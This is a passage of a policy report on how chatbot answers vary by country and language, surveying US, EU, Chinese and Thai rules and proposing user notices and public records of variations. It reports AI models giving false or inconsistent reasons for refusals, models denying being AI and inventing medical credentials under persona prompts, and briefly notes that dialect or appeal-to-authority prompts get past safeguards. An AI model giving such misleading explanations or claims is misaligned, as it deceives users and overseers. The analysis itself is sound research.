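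Journalists could request the disclosures under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts confidential commercial information. If the US embassy in Bangkok learned that its chatbot would not criticise the king, an adult using ChatGPT elsewhere in the city would probably never hear about it.

Under the final clause, the government may also test the models itself for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft did not require the government to show contractors its test questions or methods. These tests could produce some of the best evidence on how a model behaves in government use, because officials would be testing the actual product with the owner's cooperation. However, the clause gives the public no right to see the results.

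### Other federal measures

GSA's clause grew partly out of a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI". President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Disclosure to the user is therefore a partial remedy under the order, though the user here is a federal employee.

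In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the executive order. It said they should obtain at least a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. The order also allows vendors to show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. An agency could learn a lot about deliberate variation from those documents, but only in the products it is buying, and it has no general duty to publish them.

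The final GSA clause hardly mentions the principles. Instead, it requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA cut the list of principles from the clause, but agencies can still request documents and testing methods connected to them. Contractors must therefore consult the executive order and the budget office's guidance to work out what the documents should cover.

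Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. That makes it hard for a contractor to know which variations an official would want disclosed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has suggested that companies may have a duty to inform ordinary users. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, about foreign laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. He warned that a company might break the US ban on unfair or deceptive practices if it censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government. Americans do not expect an American company to apply foreign speech rules to them, so a company that did so without telling them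 could be deceiving them.

This might apply to a chatbot. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write the flyer for a user in Australia because of Thai law. If it refused a user in Ohio for the same reason, the FTC could ask whether Google had misled its American users. Google could reply that Gemini's answer had named the law. A model that refused for the same reason but gave a vague excuse would be harder to defend. Disclosure might not be a complete defence, though, because Ferguson also suggested that applying foreign speech rules to Americans could be unfair in itself.

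The letter is a warning, not a regulation, and creates no duty to report anything. A company can avoid the problem by dropping the restriction for Americans. The letter also concerns companies that comply with foreign demands, so it doesn't cover a model whose caution came from its training data.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU has more detailed rules on telling people about restrictions. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social media platforms such as YouTube to explain in their terms what they restrict and how. If YouTube blocks a video in France but leaves it up elsewhere, it must also send the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must include the legal or contractual basis for the block, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal. Where relevant, it must also include the territorial scope of the decision, which here is France.

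YouTube then sends a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. If a French authority ordered the block, YouTube must count the order in its regular transparency reports, which break such orders down by country and type of illegal content. The reports cover orders from authorities in EU member states, so a company doesn't have to include a request from Thailand or the United States.

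If ChatGPT had to follow the same procedure when it refused to write a flyer, users would know much more than they do now. But the DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry or store information that other people provide, and ChatGPT doesn't take down anything a user has posted when it refuses. A user could argue that her request is itself information she provided, and that OpenAI's terms must therefore explain which requests it restricts. It is harder to argue that OpenAI must also give her a statement of reasons for each refusal, and the law on this is unsettled.

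Some parts of ChatGPT fit the DSA better. Users can build custom versions of it and share them with the public, which resembles uploading a video. If OpenAI hid one of these versions in France, its creator should receive a statement saying so. OpenAI would not have to notify people in France who wanted to use it, because the duty is only to the person whose material is restricted.

ChatGPT's search function may also count as a search engine, because the DSA's definition includes services that search the web in response to any kind of input and return results in any format. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million users a month in the EU. OpenAI reported a monthly average of about 120 million for ChatGPT search over the six months to September 2025. The extra duties start only four months after the Commission notifies a company of its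 designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

A very large search engine has to assess its risks to free expression and elections, pay for independent audits, and publish reports on both, though it may remove confidential information from them. It must also give approved researchers access to data. The gap between Copilot's refusals in English and Greek before the European elections is the kind of problem such an assessment should find. The Commission had already designated Bing as very large, and in May 2024 it demanded documents from Microsoft about the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including Copilot.

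If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search function, these duties might not cover a flyer that the model wrote without searching the web. Even designating the whole product would not require OpenAI to publish each regional instruction. The company would have to report on serious risks, but it might describe them without listing the instructions behind them.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers the model itself, so it applies whether or not a chatbot counts as an intermediary. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The documents describe how the developer trained the model and checked the training data for bias, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. For the most capable models, they also cover fine-tuning and other adaptations.

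An official who read these documents might learn that a developer had fine-tuned its model for one country, but not necessarily how the answers had changed, because the act does not require a comparison of behaviour by country or language. Officials also have to keep confidential business information secret.

Operators receive separate information about a model's capabilities and limitations, so that they can build on it safely and follow the law. The hotel in Hamburg could use this to learn about weaknesses in the model behind its booking assistant, but the guest has no right to the same documents. The hotel must make sure the guest knows the assistant is an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not have to disclose that it has told the assistant to discuss only bookings.

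The public does get a summary of the developer's training data. It lists the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, which could help researchers find out how much text came from state media. But a list of sources doesn't show what the model learned from them.

### Laws that require models to behave differently

Other laws create regional variation by restricting what chatbots can produce. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for example by training the model further) and report it to the authorities.

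A 2024 technical standard sets a test for these duties. A provider keeps a refusal list of at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and an answer list of at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the refusal list and no more than 5% of the answer list. The answer list has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. It could still pass with answers that leave out whatever the government dislikes, because the 5% limit applies only to refusals.

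The measures neither require nor expressly forbid providers to tell users that they have withheld or changed an answer. They impose a general duty to make services more transparent, and under the 2024 standard providers are to tell users about a service's limitations and outline the model. A provider could meet that with a general sentence about accuracy. Regulators can demand far more, including explanations of the training data and the algorithm.

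The measures cover services in mainland China, so a developer could offer a less restricted model abroad. But Lipphardt and colleagues found that downloaded Chinese models were also more guarded about Chinese subjects, which suggests that Chinese developers do not fully separate their domestic and foreign models. A user in Melbourne can therefore be affected by a Chinese rule that does not apply to her, and no Chinese regulator requires the developer to tell her.

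Thailand's lèse-majesté law, by contrast, makes defaming, insulting or threatening the king a crime punishable by three to fifteen years in prison, and does not mention chatbots or notices. A developer could refuse to write the flyer to reduce its legal risk, and the wording of the offence does not stop it from saying that Thai law is the reason. The law therefore seems to allow the notice that OpenAI has promised. Other laws or a secret order might still prevent a company from explaining a particular refusal.

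The table compares the rules. The foreign-law disclosure in the first row comes from the June proposal, and the second row comes from the final GSA clause.

| Rule | Who must be told | What triggers it | Does the public see it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's June draft | The contracting officer | A model adapted to non-US law, or a planned change for that reason | No | Separate versions for other customers, emergent variation, changes for the US federal government |
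| GSA's final clause | The government as buyer | A material change that increases bias or reduces truthfulness or safeguards | No | Differences between places that have not changed over time |
| Budget office guidance | The agency buying the model | A federal purchase of a language model | Not as a rule | Products the government does not buy |
| FTC letter | Consumers, if silence would deceive them | Censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government | Only if the company discloses it | Any regular duty to report; emergent variation |
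| DSA statement of reasons | The person whose material the company restricts | Removing, hiding or demoting that material | Yes for online platforms, through a database | Probably most chatbot refusals; readers who miss the material |
| DSA reports on orders | The public | Orders from authorities in EU member states | Yes | Requests from governments outside the EU |
| DSA duties for very large services | The Commission, auditors and the public | Designation by the Commission | Yes, with confidential parts removed | A list of individual regional rules |
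| AI Act technical documents | The AI Office and national authorities on request; operators get a shorter set | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | No | A comparison of answers by country or language |
| AI Act training summary | The public | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Yes | How the data affected the answers |
| China's interim measures | Regulators; users get general information | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Only the general information | Notice that a provider withheld or changed a particular answer |

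## What are users owed when an answer has been changed for them?

None of these laws clearly gives the adult in Bangkok a right to know that ChatGPT has changed an answer for her. OpenAI has promised to tell users of its consumer products when it leaves something out for legal reasons, but it could withdraw that promise. Whether developers owe users a notice anyway depends largely on the harm done by not telling them.

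### What silence costs the user

When ChatGPT refuses outright, the user at least knows she didn't get what she asked for. But suppose she asks for the main criticisms of Thailand's monarchy, and a filter removes two serious ones from the answer and leaves three mild ones. She will probably think the list is complete, and so be misled even if every sentence in it is true.

Every answer leaves something out, so omission can't be wrong in itself. Someone who asks for a three-line summary expects gaps. An omission misleads when the user would reasonably expect the missing material and can't guess that someone removed it.

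The FTC asked for comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy that would apply a similar test to companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers, contrary to what consumers reasonably expect. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the idea of reasonable expectations amorphous and points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

People also can't look elsewhere for something if they don't know it is missing. In the Oversight Board's tests, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every critical flyer and limerick, so a user in Melbourne whose chatbot refused could have switched to one of them. A user in Bangkok has less to gain from switching if every service there follows the same law, but she would still learn from a notice that the law caused the gap and that writing the flyer herself might be a crime.

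If ChatGPT answers one adult and refuses another, the second can fairly ask why. There may be a good reason, as there is for some of the limits on the fifteen-year-old in Toronto. But people can only contest a reason they know about, so an adult whom OpenAI's software has mistaken for a teenager can't correct the error until she learns of it.

A newspaper's readers mostly see the same edition and can discuss what is in it, but nobody else sees the answer that ChatGPT gives to one user. A developer could object that newspapers don't explain to readers why they left a story out, but this difference weakens the objection. The objection is weaker still when the user can't choose the product.

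### Article 19 and Principle 23

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects people's freedom to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the official interpretation of the article, applies it to political discussion and to expression on the internet.

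Governments may restrict this freedom only by law, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate to a purpose that the treaty lists, such as protecting national security or other people's reputations. The law must be public and precise enough for people to know how to comply with it. An official's private request to a developer for gentler answers about the king is not a law, so it doesn't meet the first requirement. Even when there is a proper law, people will find it hard to question if they can't tell when a company is applying it to them.

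However, the treaty binds states, not OpenAI. The committee expects governments to protect people from companies that interfere with these freedoms, as far as the rights can apply between private parties. It also wants authorities to give reasons when they refuse to release information, but that concerns information held by public bodies. Article 19 therefore applies more directly to a ministry's chatbot or a state school's app than to ChatGPT.

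The committee wrote its interpretation before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In October 2025, the officials who monitor free expression for the UN and three regional organisations applied the same right to generative AI in a *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They asked companies to give users enough information to interpret a system's output, but did not specifically call for a notice on each changed answer.

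A developer might argue that freedom of expression includes the freedom to stay silent, as the committee accepts for opinions, so nobody can make it write a flyer. A duty to give notice would still let it refuse, as long as it gave the real reason.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set a standard of expected conduct for companies, but a user could not enforce them in court. According to the UN's commentary, the responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws". Under Principle 23, a company should obey local law and respect human rights, and when the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. The commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, adds that a company that can't fully respect the rights should respect them as far as possible and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

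BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists several ways to respond to a conflicting law, including complying in an alternative way, challenging the law in court, delaying and leaving the country. In Thailand, OpenAI could comply in an alternative way by refusing only what the law forbids, only for users there, and telling them why. The lèse-majesté law does not itself forbid such a notice, so if OpenAI gave none, it would restrict its users more than that law requires, which is hard to reconcile with Principle 23.

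Neither Principle 23 nor its commentary mentions notices to individual users, so this is an inference. Principle 21 covers what companies should communicate about their effects on human rights, and an annual report could arguably satisfy it. Under the same principle, communication should not endanger the people affected or the company's staff, so OpenAI could leave a detail out of a notice to protect its employees. The case for a message in the answer itself is based more on practicality than on these principles, because a user in Bangkok is unlikely to read an annual report before she asks a question.

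Some governments order companies to keep a restriction secret. Norway advises its companies to contact the nearest Norwegian embassy or the foreign ministry if a host country makes such a demand and it seems to conflict with international guidelines. Global NAPs, which collects national plans for applying the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, lists no comparable advice from any other country under Principle 23.

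### Which changes need a notice

If a developer marked every adjustment, the important ones would be hard to notice. The table groups changes into four kinds, with a suggestion for what users should get for each.

| Kind of change | Example | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless adaptation | A recipe in grams; German tenancy law for a user in Hamburg | No notice, but the answer should name the country whose law it describes |
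| Omitted content | A filter removes serious criticisms of the Thai king | A notice in the answer, every time |
| Altered framing | ChatGPT describes a disputed province as a government requires | A notice if an outside demand changed the answer |
| Lower quality | Weaker answers in Swahili; a switch to a smaller model | Published test results for each language; a notice when the switch happens |

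Giving a recipe in grams misleads nobody, but adapting an answer to local law is riskier because the model may pick the wrong country. In Wang and Suresh's tests, models gave China's rules to people just because they had written in Chinese. Opening the answer with a phrase like "Under German law" is enough for the reader to spot such a mistake.

Changes in framing are the hardest to judge because there is often no neutral version to compare them with. One side may reject even the word "disputed". A workable test is whether the developer would have given a different answer without the outside demand. If so, the user should know who made the demand.

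If a product openly takes a viewpoint, a permanent label could be enough. The Estonian school app could display a note that it follows the national syllabus, and a ministry's chatbot could state that it gives the ministry's position. The hotel assistant in Hamburg need only explain that it handles nothing but bookings. But if the hotel had told it to push the most expensive rooms, the guest would need to know, because she might otherwise mistake a sales pitch for advice.

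When quality is lower for some users, the developer usually can't tell which particular answers are worse. A warning on every reply in Swahili would give readers nothing to act on, whereas published scores would let them compare products or try another language. The developer can, however, tell users when they have been switched to a smaller model, because its own software makes the switch.

Emergent omissions can't trigger a notice, because no rule applies when the model answers. Testing and publication are the only remedies there.

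### Whether people pay attention

The usual objection to notices is that people stop reading them if they see them constantly. There is little evidence either way for chatbots. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) cites a 2024 user study by Metzger and colleagues in which telling people in advance about possible inaccuracies did not reduce their trust. That is a reason to doubt general warnings such as "answers may vary by country", but the study didn't test a specific message shown at the point where something is missing.

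Social media offers a closer comparison. In 2024, after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began telling users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal. According to the Board, Meta published evidence that it had notified users. This shows that such notices are feasible on a large scale, but not that people read or understood them.

How often notices appear depends on what triggers them. If a rule about the king affects one question in 1,000, someone who asks ten questions a day will see a notice about once every 100 days. If ChatGPT also announced every converted unit and local spelling, they might see several a day and soon ignore them all. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit notices to omissions and outside demands, but not to abandon them.

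A notice can also be useful when most people skip it. A journalist needs only one screenshot to ask OpenAI which law it applied.

### What the Oversight Board wants notices to contain

The Oversight Board recommends a "clear and specific notice" that identifies the jurisdiction and the restriction. A message that ChatGPT "can't help with that" or a vague reference to local laws would not meet this standard. If ChatGPT changes an answer for an adult in Bangkok because of Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, the notice should name both the country and the ban.

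Because the notice names the jurisdiction, a user in Melbourne who received it could also see at once that the developer was applying Thai law in Australia, and complain.

In its fullest form, the Board's recommendation covers answers that a company has refused or that have been influenced by legal restrictions, company policy, formal government requests or informal government pressure. The Board repeats the recommendation near the end of its report but mentions only legal restrictions. The fuller version is better because, under the narrower one, a government could avoid publicity by pressing companies informally instead of passing a law.

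Informal pressure is harder to describe in a notice, though. There may be no law to name, and an official's remark at a meeting may or may not have been a request. A developer could still write that it had limited the answer after a request from the Thai government. It is less clear what the developer should do if its staff softened the answers because they expected a complaint.

Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, uses a looser standard in *An Export We Don't Want*. Suzor wants transparency when law or government pressure has "likely" influenced an answer. Under that standard, a developer couldn't stay silent merely because it lacked proof of the cause. But it might attach notices to answers that no government had affected, and users would then learn to distrust the notices.

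### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Notices are needed even when models explain their refusals, because those explanations can be misleading. In the Oversight Board's tests, Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping. The explanation in one refusal was that it does not produce material that attacks "specific world leaders and public figures". But it wrote all five flyers against each of Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's President Erdoğan.

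Claude Sonnet 4's supposed rule against flyers about any political figure was no more consistent. It refused all five requests about the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote four of the five flyers requested against Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile. Eight of the ten models sometimes said they couldn't make material against particular leaders but made such material at other times, mostly against leaders of permissive countries.

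A user who asked about only one leader would have no reason to doubt the explanation, and might even admire it for being even-handed. A false reason can therefore be worse than none, because it discourages her from trying another model.

These explanations are unreliable because a model writes them the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by producing plausible text. It has no log of which training example or instruction led to the refusal. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal over the Thai king looked like an ideal notice because it named both the jurisdiction and the restriction, but nobody had checked whether it was true.

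An operator's instructions can also make a model less open about being an AI. Diep told 16 downloadable models to act as various professionals and asked how they had acquired their expertise. Without a professional role, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies. They did so far less often when told to act as a renowned neurosurgeon, and some described medical training they had never had.

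| Instruction | Replies that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon role only | 22.7% |
| Role described as roleplay | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |

A general instruction to be honest made little difference, while one about the exact subject nearly tripled the rate of acknowledgement. Even then, a third of replies contained none, and the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another. None of the questions directly asked whether the model was an AI, and Diep did not test whether models would admit to a legal restriction. Still, a developer that relied on a system prompt instruction to produce its notices should expect many to be missing.

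Diep also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that medical disclaimers had become rarer from one generation of models to the next. If a notice depends on how the model happens to behave, an update can remove it.

It is safer for the developer's software to add the notice. If a filter removes part of an answer, the program that runs the filter has a record of which rule it applied and can attach a fixed message. If the rule is a line in the system prompt, the model carries it out, so the developer would need a second program to detect when that happens. Fine-tuning is the hardest case, because the restriction is then part of the model and nothing records its use. The developer could add a notice whenever a question touches the restricted subject, but some of those notices would be false alarms.

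### What web pages and social media tell people

The web has had a standard notice for legal restrictions since 2016. When a browser requests a page, the server replies with a status code, such as 404 for a page it can't find. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) defined the code 451 for pages that a server withholds because of a legal demand. The notice should explain who made the demand, which law applies, and which people and material it covers.

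That explanation would meet the Oversight Board's standard and go slightly further, since it names whoever made the demand. But the Board only recommends such an explanation, and Bray warned that some authorities might forbid a company to reveal that they had made a demand.

Few websites adopted the code in its early years. *ICLab* (2019), a paper on a system for measuring internet censorship, reported only 23 websites that returned it, as seen from 21 countries. WordPress.com displayed a page explaining that it was complying with local laws and court orders, while two pornographic sites blocked in Russia returned the code without an explanation.

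Websites have often used other messages instead. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) checked 7,081 websites before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and found 74 that had stopped working normally for visitors from three European locations. Forty returned the older code for "Forbidden" with a page that mentioned the GDPR, and seven used 451. One games site returned an empty page with the code for "Page Not Found", which gave European visitors a false reason.

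A website can return a 451 code even when nobody has demanded a block. According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT 3.0*, most of the 451 codes that its news-collecting software meets come from small American news outlets that block Europeans to avoid complying with the GDPR. Those outlets could have complied and stayed open. A chatbot developer could likewise write "for legal reasons" when it had decided that a market wasn't worth the trouble, so a notice should separate what the law requires from what the company chose.

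Many blocked users get no useful message. *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, tested 10,000 popular web domains in 2024 and found 546 that restricted users in Cuba. Of these, 88% gave no informative reason. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) identified 125 network locations where internet providers blocked sanctioned Russian outlets, and in 74% of cases the user did not learn why. Some providers showed a generic page that they also used for copyright cases. If chatbot notices are equally voluntary, many developers will probably do no better.

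Social media companies make their restrictions more visible. When X withholds an account in one country, people there see a message in its place. In March 2026, visitors to several Indian accounts critical of the government saw a message that X had withheld the accounts "in IN in response to a legal demand", the Indian news site The Wire reported. They learned which account was missing, that the block applied to India, and that it followed a legal demand, but not who had made the demand or what the account had done.

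The account holders learned a little more. According to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026), X's message to them named the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology but cited "legal restrictions" without giving grounds for the order. This fits the problem Bray foresaw ten years earlier.

These thin notices have still been useful. In May 2025, after India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, the company advised the people affected to go to court and gave them the websites of legal aid organisations, according to The Wire. Storyboard18's *X's Global Affairs account withheld in India* (2025) reported that users in India found X's own government affairs account withheld a day after the company disclosed the orders. The notice on that page made the withholding obvious. In July 2025, when several international news organisations lost access to their Indian audience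 on X, the words "legal demand" prompted the Committee to Protect Journalists to call for transparency, according to JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency*.

Notifying individual users doesn't create a public record. X used to send the addresses of withheld posts to Lumen, a database of takedown notices, but The Wire reported in 2024 that X had stopped. Since then, anyone who wants to know how much X withholds in India has had to collect users' notices one by one.

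An order to withhold content would be even harder to challenge if it applied to a chatbot. When a post is withheld, its author receives a notice and has a motive to challenge the order. If ChatGPT leaves criticism of the king out of an answer, there is no author to notify, so only the user who asked is in a position to object, and she has to know that the criticism is missing.

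## What should a public record of variations contain, and what may stay confidential?

If ChatGPT told the adult in Bangkok that Thai law had shortened her answer, nobody else would find out. A journalist, a business choosing a model or a user in Melbourne would need a public record of variations, which is a list of deliberate differences. This record is one of four things a developer could publish, and it isn't enough by itself.

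### Four things a developer could publish

A developer could publish the full text of its regional prompts and filter rules, as Anthropic and xAI already do for some of their system prompts. Or it could describe each deliberate rule in a public record and keep the text private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions, including whether they disclose how their rules for users, or for their models' behaviour, differ between regions. Disclosing this would come close to providing such a record.

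The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Harder questions may explain part of the fall, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier questions unchanged. But companies also cooperated less. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, half as many as the year before.

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI commits to "further transparency" when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, for example because of local laws. A public record of variations could fulfil that commitment.

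Evaluation results by region and language would show how answers differ. OpenAI already reports how well its models meet its standards for teenagers, and it could compare answers in Thai and English in the same way. The Oversight Board wants developers to find, report and correct cases where a model has unintentionally learned a restrictive speech law, and they can't do that without such tests.

Developers could also publish how many answers each rule affects. Social media companies publish similar counts. In a report on Türkiye, Meta gives the number of requests it received from courts and administrative authorities to remove content from Facebook and Instagram, and their outcomes. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to count government requests that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's own rules. This matters because an official can use a company's rules to get a post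 removed without invoking any law.

AI developers publish much less about enforcement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 different restrictions in 30 developers' policies, but little public information about how the developers enforced them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, rated progress between 2025 and 2026 on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading companies and limited elsewhere.

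| What the developer publishes | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of prompts and filter rules | The exact wording, including mistakes and loopholes | How often the model obeys; restrictions added by fine-tuning; usually the reasons |
| A record of each deliberate rule | What the developer chose, why and for whom | Emergent differences; whether the rule works as described |
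| Evaluation results by region and language | How answers differ, whatever the cause | Who wanted the difference; anything the tests left out |
| Counts of affected answers | How much a rule is used | Whether each refusal was justified; changes that no software logs |

A record combined with test results would give the public most of what it needs. Counts indicate scale, but they can mislead. If people in Bangkok stopped asking about the king because they expected a refusal, the count would fall even though the rule had not changed. The full text is most useful to an auditor, who can check whether the record describes it fairly.

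### What an entry could look like

Suppose a developer restricted what its chatbot writes about the Thai king. The law in this entry is real, but the rule, the letter and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The chatbot does not write flyers, poems or slogans that criticise the king. It still answers factual questions, including questions about prosecutions for insulting him. |
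| Where it applies | To users in Thailand, in every language. It does not apply anywhere else, or to products that operators build. |
| Legal basis | Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code, which does not mention chatbots |
| Who asked for it | A Thai ministry, by letter. There was no court order. |
| Point in the system | A filter that checks finished replies |
| Start date | 1 September 2026 |
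| Effect on users | A notice naming the law replaces the reply. In October the filter withheld 2,100 replies, about one in every 1,000 sent to users in Thailand. |
| Test results | See the next table |

The legal basis and the source of the request need separate fields because they may not match. Here a reader can see that a ministry asked for the rule, that no court ordered it, and that the company relied on a law written for human speakers. A Thai lawyer could argue that the company had restricted more than the law requires. If a contract stopped the company from naming who asked, the entry could at least mention the contract. On their index, Wan and colleagues generally give credit to developers who do this, as long as the developers make the obligation clear.

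An entry on a regional variation should also cover what happens elsewhere, a detail that is easy to forget. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a study of companies' privacy policies, found disclosures that appeared only in sections for particular regions. The policies had no matching statement for other readers, such as "We do not sell data from non-California residents", so those readers could not tell whether the practice affected them. Similarly, a user in Melbourne who found an entry headed "Thailand" would not know whether the rule applied to her unless the entry limited it to Thailand.

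For the tests, imagine that the developer sent 200 different requests for each figure below. The percentages are refusals.

| Request | Bangkok, in English | Bangkok, in Thai | Melbourne, in English | Melbourne, in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and poems, filter on | 98% | 97% | 4% | 31% |
| Critical flyers and poems, filter off | 5% | 33% | 4% | 30% |
| Factual questions, filter on | 2% | 14% | 1% | 2% |

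Turning the filter off makes almost no difference in Melbourne, which matches the entry. But the model refuses about three in ten requests in Thai even without the filter, wherever the user is. Nobody chose that, so the description of the rule omits it. The last row shows a separate fault in Bangkok, where 14% of factual questions in Thai get a refusal, although the rule is not supposed to affect factual questions. An outside auditor could not have produced the row with the filter off.

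### Where the fields fit badly

The same fields work less well for ChatGPT's version for teenagers. "Where it applies" has no useful answer, because the rules depend on the user's age, not location. Readers instead need to know how OpenAI decides who is under 18, how often it is wrong and how an adult can correct the mistake. Several countries have laws on children's safety online, so the legal basis might differ between countries even if the rule is the same. The tests would have to compare users of different ages instead of different cities, for instance a fifteen-year-old and an adult in Toronto.

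The hotel in Hamburg fits even less well. No law requires its booking assistant to discuss only bookings, and the hotel alone asked for that limit. The start date is whenever an employee last edited the prompt. OpenAI didn't write the rule and has no test results for it. If OpenAI's record included every limit that operators set, readers would struggle to find the entries about governments. The hotel could tell its guests about the limit in the assistant's opening message. OpenAI's record would then need only one general entry explaining what operators may change.

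Some operators' products should have full entries in the record because their users can't easily switch to another product. Estonia's school app is an example. Most of the fields would suit it, and its entry would list the national curriculum beside the legal basis. The ministry or the programme that runs the app would have to supply some of the information.

### Why the list needs test results

Searching a company's documents will not reveal emergent variation, so even a complete and honest list based on them would leave out the Thai-language refusals in the invented tests.

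A list may also describe what the company intends more accurately than what its product does. OpenAI admits in the 2025 Spec that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* reports that Microsoft's Copilot varied about as much by language on American elections as on European ones, blocking 96% of prompts in English and 20% in German.

A public record would still help users judge a model's explanations of its behaviour. In the Oversight Board's tests, several models cited a rule against criticising named leaders. If the record contained no such rule, users would know to distrust that explanation.

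A public record that counted only refusals would miss some of the largest differences. When the Oversight Board asked DeepSeek-R1 for its opinion of political leaders and institutions, the model almost never declined, but 84% of its answers about those in China were favourable, compared with 2% of its answers about those in Turkey. There were only 56 answers for each country, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

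Developers can't test every subject in every language, so they have to select questions, and they could pick ones that make their models look good. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and prompts. That lets outsiders repeat it, but the developer can also train its next model on the published prompts. No company on the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A sensible compromise would be to publish most of the prompts and let an independent auditor keep the rest secret and change them regularly.

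### Arguments for secrecy

Publishing a rule can help people get round it. If a developer posted the phrases that trigger its filter for sexualised images of real people, abusers would reword their requests, and the people in the pictures would be harmed. The phrases should therefore stay confidential, but the subject of the rule can be public, since anyone can discover it from a refusal. Abusers can try to evade the filter even without a list of phrases. Klyman cites research in which prompts with uncommon dialects or appeals to authority got past models' safeguards.

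Regional differences are harder to handle, because a list of countries where the developer blocks such images also shows where it doesn't, and an abuser could connect through one of the other countries. Hiding the list would slow some people down, but blocking the images everywhere would protect the victims better and leave no regional difference to hide.

Operators worry that a competitor could copy in seconds a prompt that can take months to test. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, written on behalf of companies that sell to the US government, points out that providers of commercial models generally keep their internals and testing methods private, and that contractors can't force them to disclose them. These are good reasons to keep the wording of prompts confidential, but users mostly need to know what a prompt is for.

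*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosure changes how much a chatbot persuades people. Everyone in the experiment talked to the same persuasive chatbot. Telling people prominently that it was an AI did not meaningfully change how much it persuaded them. When the disclosure also covered the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions, it persuaded them less. The experiment disclosed the aim and the instructions together, so it can't show whether disclosing the aim alone would be enough.

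The result also suggests that some operators would lose sales if they disclosed a sales goal. The hotel would lose revenue, but it wouldn't lose a trade secret. OpenAI gives operators broad freedom because it believes that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market", but customers can't choose to avoid a restrictive operator unless they know about the restrictions.

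Publication can also expose private people. Suppose a French court orders a developer to stop its chatbot from repeating an old conviction under a man's name. A complete public entry about the order would itself link him to the conviction. The developer could publish one entry for all such orders in France, giving their number and legal basis but no names. It could also combine the figures for small countries where a count of one or two might identify someone.

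To test whether refusals vary with its users' religion, the developer would have to ask users their religion or guess it, and Klyman warns that enforcing policies already involves closely monitoring what users write. The developer can answer much of the same question without anyone's data by testing artificial accounts with invented profiles.

People will consult a public record one entry at a time, so it should be searchable by country and subject, with a short summary of recent changes. Ordinary users mostly won't read a long list, and depend on notices in the answers themselves. Entries should also be available in local languages, so the Thai entry should be in Thai. The Global Network Initiative asks companies to disclose government interventions where possible and to communicate clearly in local languages.

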